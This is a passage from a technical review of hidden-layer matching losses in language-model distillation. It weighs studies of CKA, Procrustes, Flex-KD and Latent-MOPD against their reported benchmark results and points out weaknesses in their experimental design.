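Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, argue that CKA is the wrong target because it can be nearly perfect while the angles between the representations of texts differ. They propose two alternatives, the squared Procrustes distance described earlier and the Gram loss, ‖K_T − K_S‖, where K_T and K_S are the teacher's and student's inner-product matrices. Either loss is zero only if every inner product in the student equals the teacher's. A learned projection can reach zero error even when the inner products differ.

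Their theorem against CKA replaces the teacher's matrix K with (1 − ε)K + εJ, where every entry of J is 1. If two texts have vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and ε = 0.36, the new vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The angle between them shrinks from 180 to about 106 degrees, yet CKA is still 1. But this change only shrinks every vector by the same factor and then shifts them all by the same amount, and CKA ignores both by design. The Procrustes distance in its usual form, which centres and rescales both sets of vectors, would ignore them too.

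A better argument is that CKA neglects small components. Student A, which keeps only topic in the football and bank example, has a CKA loss of 0.003, so further training on that loss would do almost nothing to add tone. Procrustes distance leaves more room for improvement. A simulation by Bhattarai and colleagues supports this argument. They adjusted a set of 500-dimensional vectors to match a teacher's 22,026 nearly perpendicular vectors in 1,000 dimensions. Training on CKA brought the CKA score close to perfect, but the number of nearly perpendicular vectors fell sharply. Training on Procrustes distance or the Gram loss kept the most vectors nearly perpendicular.

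The results with language models are less clear. Bhattarai and colleagues distilled BERT-Large into a smaller BERT on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). The hidden-layer loss applied to one pair of layers.

| Training signal | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
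| Labels and KL | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| Labels, KL and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Labels, KL and Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| KL and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.1 |
| KL and Procrustes | 51.0 | 63.4 | 79.1 |
| CKA alone | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes alone | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |

Procrustes did best when students were trained with all three signals, but it did worse than CKA on every task when they were trained without the labels. The argument about geometry does not explain this reversal. Procrustes's lead over CKA on RTE was also only three questions out of 277. It is unsurprising that the students trained on a hidden-layer loss alone collapsed, because that loss does not train the final classifier.

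In a larger test, Bhattarai and colleagues distilled a 13-billion-parameter OPT model into a 1.3-billion-parameter one and measured how well it followed instructions. Using CKA or Procrustes in the hidden-layer loss made little difference. ROUGE-L on three sets of instructions was 11.00, 17.57 and 8.30 with CKA, and 11.11, 17.59 and 8.33 with Procrustes. These students learned from written answers and the hidden-layer loss, with no KL term. They scored higher than published students trained on the teacher's outputs, by about two points on the second set. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on the same answers without the hidden-layer loss, so it can't show how much that loss contributed.

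### Matching only what affects the output

The case for weighting directions by their effect on the output applies to training as well. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, propose a method called Flex-KD that selects teacher coordinates by their effect on the output:

1. For each coordinate hᵢ of the teacher's vector, compute Gᵢ, the average over the training texts of |∂f/∂hᵢ|. Here f is a single number computed from the output, the sum of the log-probabilities of all possible answers or tokens.
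2. Keep as many coordinates as the student has dimensions, choosing those with the largest Gᵢ.
3. Pair each kept coordinate with one student coordinate, and minimise Σₘ (1 − Cₘ)², where Cₘ is the correlation between the two members of pair m.

Saadi and Wang checked the ranking by deleting coordinates from the teacher. On three tasks, deleting the half with the lowest Gᵢ had little effect, while deleting the coordinates with the highest Gᵢ quickly ruined performance. They then compared students trained with each loss. In the table, the first row shows accuracy, the second shows the average score on five tasks, and the others show ROUGE-L.

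| Test and student | Outputs only | Projection | CKA | Flex-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 (124 million) | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| Five language tasks, GPT-2 (124 million) | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Instructions, GPT-2 (120 million) | 20.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Instructions, OPT (1.3 billion) | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Instructions, Llama (1.3 billion) | 23.9 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 25.8 |
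| News summaries, BART (80 million) | 27.4 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.5 |

Flex-KD scores highest in every row, though often by less than a point. CKA helped less here than in Dasgupta and Cohn's experiments, and it slightly lowered two of the scores. The large gain in the last row is less certain than it looks because Saadi and Wang copied the other three scores in that row from Dasgupta and Cohn instead of training those students themselves.

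Selecting coordinates by their effect on the output is a sounder idea than this way of measuring that effect. Because the method ranks single coordinates, a rotated copy of the teacher could lead to a different selection even though it gives the same answers. Summing the log-probabilities can also hide an important coordinate. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, a coordinate that raises one word's score and lowers the other's by the same amount has a gradient of zero, although it determines which word is more likely to come next. The same coordinate may have a nonzero gradient on other texts, so an average over the dataset is less likely to miss it than any single gradient.

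### High similarity in a model that does not work

In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) trained a student to match its teacher's representations using CKA, its outputs using KL divergence, or both. The student was a copy of the teacher, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that kept only the input and output embeddings, with all the decoder layers reset to random weights.

| Training signal | CKA with teacher | Perplexity relative to teacher | Same top token as teacher |
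|---|---|---|---|
| CKA alone | 0.999 | about 3,000,000× | about 0% |
| Outputs alone | 0.894 | 1.02× | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07× | 92% |

A student can therefore have almost perfect CKA and be useless. According to Han, this happens because CKA ignores rotations, while the unembedding turns rotated vectors into the wrong scores. The lower value in the second row is not a sign of much difference either, because CKA barely distinguished broken models from working ones here. Models that Han had only partly damaged already scored about 0.90 before any repair.

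The comparison is unfair to CKA in that the CKA loss used only the last token of each text, while the output loss used every token. The output loss also failed when Han limited it to the last token, giving a perplexity more than 700 times the teacher's. CKA alone gave a similar result, 742 times the teacher's perplexity, when Han had reset 40% of the middle layers.

Han also distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into an undamaged one of 0.5 billion, using a learned projection for the hidden layers. The student began with a perplexity of 21.15. Training on outputs lowered this to 20.77, adding the projection loss gave 20.94, and the projection loss alone raised it above a million. Adding the projection loss was slightly worse than training on outputs alone in all three training runs. This agrees with the weak results for projections in the other studies, but is weak evidence about CKA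 or Flex-KD. Training on outputs also improved the pretrained student by only 2%, so an extra loss had little room to help.

### Latent-MOPD: one student and six teachers

*Latent-MOPD* makes the strongest recent case for hidden-layer matching. Its student is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its six teachers all share the student's tokenizer. Three of the teachers have the same size and lineage as the student, and each had further training in mathematics, code or logic. The other three are separately developed 7-billion-parameter models.

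The CKA comparison before training used 192 prompts, 64 from each subject. This gave 24,568 token positions, enough to keep the chance level of CKA below 0.1 even for the wider teachers. Within the family, CKA averaged between 0.987 and 0.992 over the first 25 layers and between 0.945 and 0.962 over the last three. The researchers took this drop as a reason to match the last three layers.

The drop in CKA depended heavily on a few dimensions. Removing the 1% with the largest average activation (15 dimensions in the smaller models and 36 in the larger) raised same-family CKA at the last layer from about 0.9 to between 0.948 and 0.976. The lowest same-family scores were then at layers 18, 19 and 22. For the larger teachers, the lowest score was still at layer 13, but it rose from about 0.12 to between 0.430 and 0.451. The middle layers therefore differ across the two groups, but by much less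 than the raw score indicates.

In training, the student writes a response and the teacher for that subject evaluates it. The student learns from the teacher's token probabilities and from its hidden vectors. The hidden-layer loss is

L = (λ/d) ‖g(s)/‖g(s)‖ − t/‖t‖‖²

where s and t are the student's and teacher's vectors, d is the teacher's width and λ is a fixed weight. The map g leaves s unchanged for teachers of equal width and is a learned projection for the wider ones. Since the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, this is the cosine loss of DistilBERT in another form. Over each same-family teacher's first ten updates, the weight of the hidden-layer loss falls from 1 to 0 and that of the token loss rises from 0 to 1. With three teachers taking turns, hidden-layer matching ends after 30 of the 62 updates.

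The table gives a combined score, scaled so that the untrained student scores 0 and the best teacher for each benchmark scores 1. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Training signal | Same-family teachers | Larger teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Hidden vectors only, last layer | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Hidden vectors only, last three layers | 0.73 | – |
| Hidden vectors only, all layers | 0.64 | – |
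| Both, last layer | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Both, last three layers | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Both, last three layers, constant weights | 0.94 | – |

With same-family teachers, the student trained on both signals beat the student trained on tokens alone on all nine benchmarks. Matching three layers was better than matching one on eight of the nine. With the larger teachers, matching one layer worked as well as matching three. No student was trained to match layers 18 to 22, so the results do not show whether the raw or the corrected CKA profile is the better guide to choosing layers.

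The schedule makes the source of the improvement uncertain. With constant weights, adding the hidden-layer loss raised the score only from 0.90 to 0.94. The rest of the gain came with the gradual switch, which also changes the weight of the token loss. Training a student on tokens alone, with the same gradual increase in weight, would show how much of the improvement depends on matching hidden vectors. The main results also omit variation between training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

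Training on hidden vectors alone could also be fragile. When the researchers mixed prompts for different same-family teachers in the same update and matched all layers, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 84.1% to 9.8% by update 30. When they used one teacher per update, with the same teachers and loss, accuracy rose to 91.7% by the end of training. Averaging the corrections from three teachers may produce a poor update even if each teacher is a good target by itself.

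### When a better teacher does not help

The larger teachers in Latent-MOPD beat the same-family ones on five of the six benchmarks common to both experiments, yet their student did worse on all six. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the best larger teacher scored 64.4 and its group's student scored 39.4, while the best same-family teacher scored 56.5 and its group's student scored 50.8. Students trained on tokens alone showed the same pattern, so hidden-layer matching did not cause it. The same-family teachers started much closer to the student by CKA, which may have made them easier to learn from. But they also shared its size and much of its training, and comparing two groups of teachers is not enough to separate these explanations.

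Vision-language models show a similar result. In *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students*, Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues (2026) distilled five CLIP-style image encoders, which learn to match images with captions, into four small students. They then connected each student to a language model and tested it on questions about images. Stronger teachers often did not produce better students. With one of the two language models, two of the four student designs did not improve as the teachers grew. The gap between teacher and student widened from 3.7 points with a medium-sized CLIP teacher to 8.38 with the largest, roughly what one would expect if the teachers improved and the students did not.

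The evidence weakens the common assumption in distillation that the best available model is the best teacher, although it comes from image encoders and some students did gain from larger teachers. A small student may be unable to reproduce what makes a large teacher better, and training it harder to match the teacher would not remove that limit.

### Similarity or an extra training signal

These experiments show that a hidden-layer loss can improve a student, but not that greater similarity to the teacher causes the improvement. Such a loss also gives each layer a direct error signal, whereas the error from the output passes back through all the later layers. This could speed up or stabilise training even if the student's final similarity to the teacher did not matter. The gains in small students with random starting weights, and the failures to converge with other losses, fit that explanation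 well.

In Latent-MOPD, the mismatch with all three same-family teachers kept falling after the hidden-layer loss was switched off, from 30–39% of its first recorded value at that point to 13–19% by the end of training. The student was writing different responses by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but training on tokens alone seems to have been enough to continue the convergence. Similarity may therefore be partly a result of learning the teacher's outputs well. The same-family students that learned only from hidden vectors are a weak counterexample, because they shared the teachers' axes, which makes matching the final vectors close to matching the outputs.

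Training two more students could help separate the explanations. One would learn the teacher's token probabilities through small prediction heads attached to its middle layers, which would give those layers a direct training signal without requiring their vectors to match the teacher's. The other would learn to match the hidden vectors of an equally capable model that is not its teacher. If both improved as much as a student that matches its own teacher, similarity to that teacher would not be the reason for the improvement. If neither did, the case for similarity would be much stronger, especially if students with closer matches on new texts also performed better at the same KL divergence.

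Anyone ranking students also needs to know which of them were trained to increase a similarity score. In Han's experiment with partly damaged models, training on CKA alone gave a score of 0.998 on texts like those used in training but 0.53 on texts from another domain. Adding texts from the other domain to the training set raised the score there to 0.996, but the model still needed the output loss to work. A student trained on CKA has an unfair advantage in a ranking by CKA, so the comparison should use texts unlike those used in training and a different measure, such as shared nearest neighbours.
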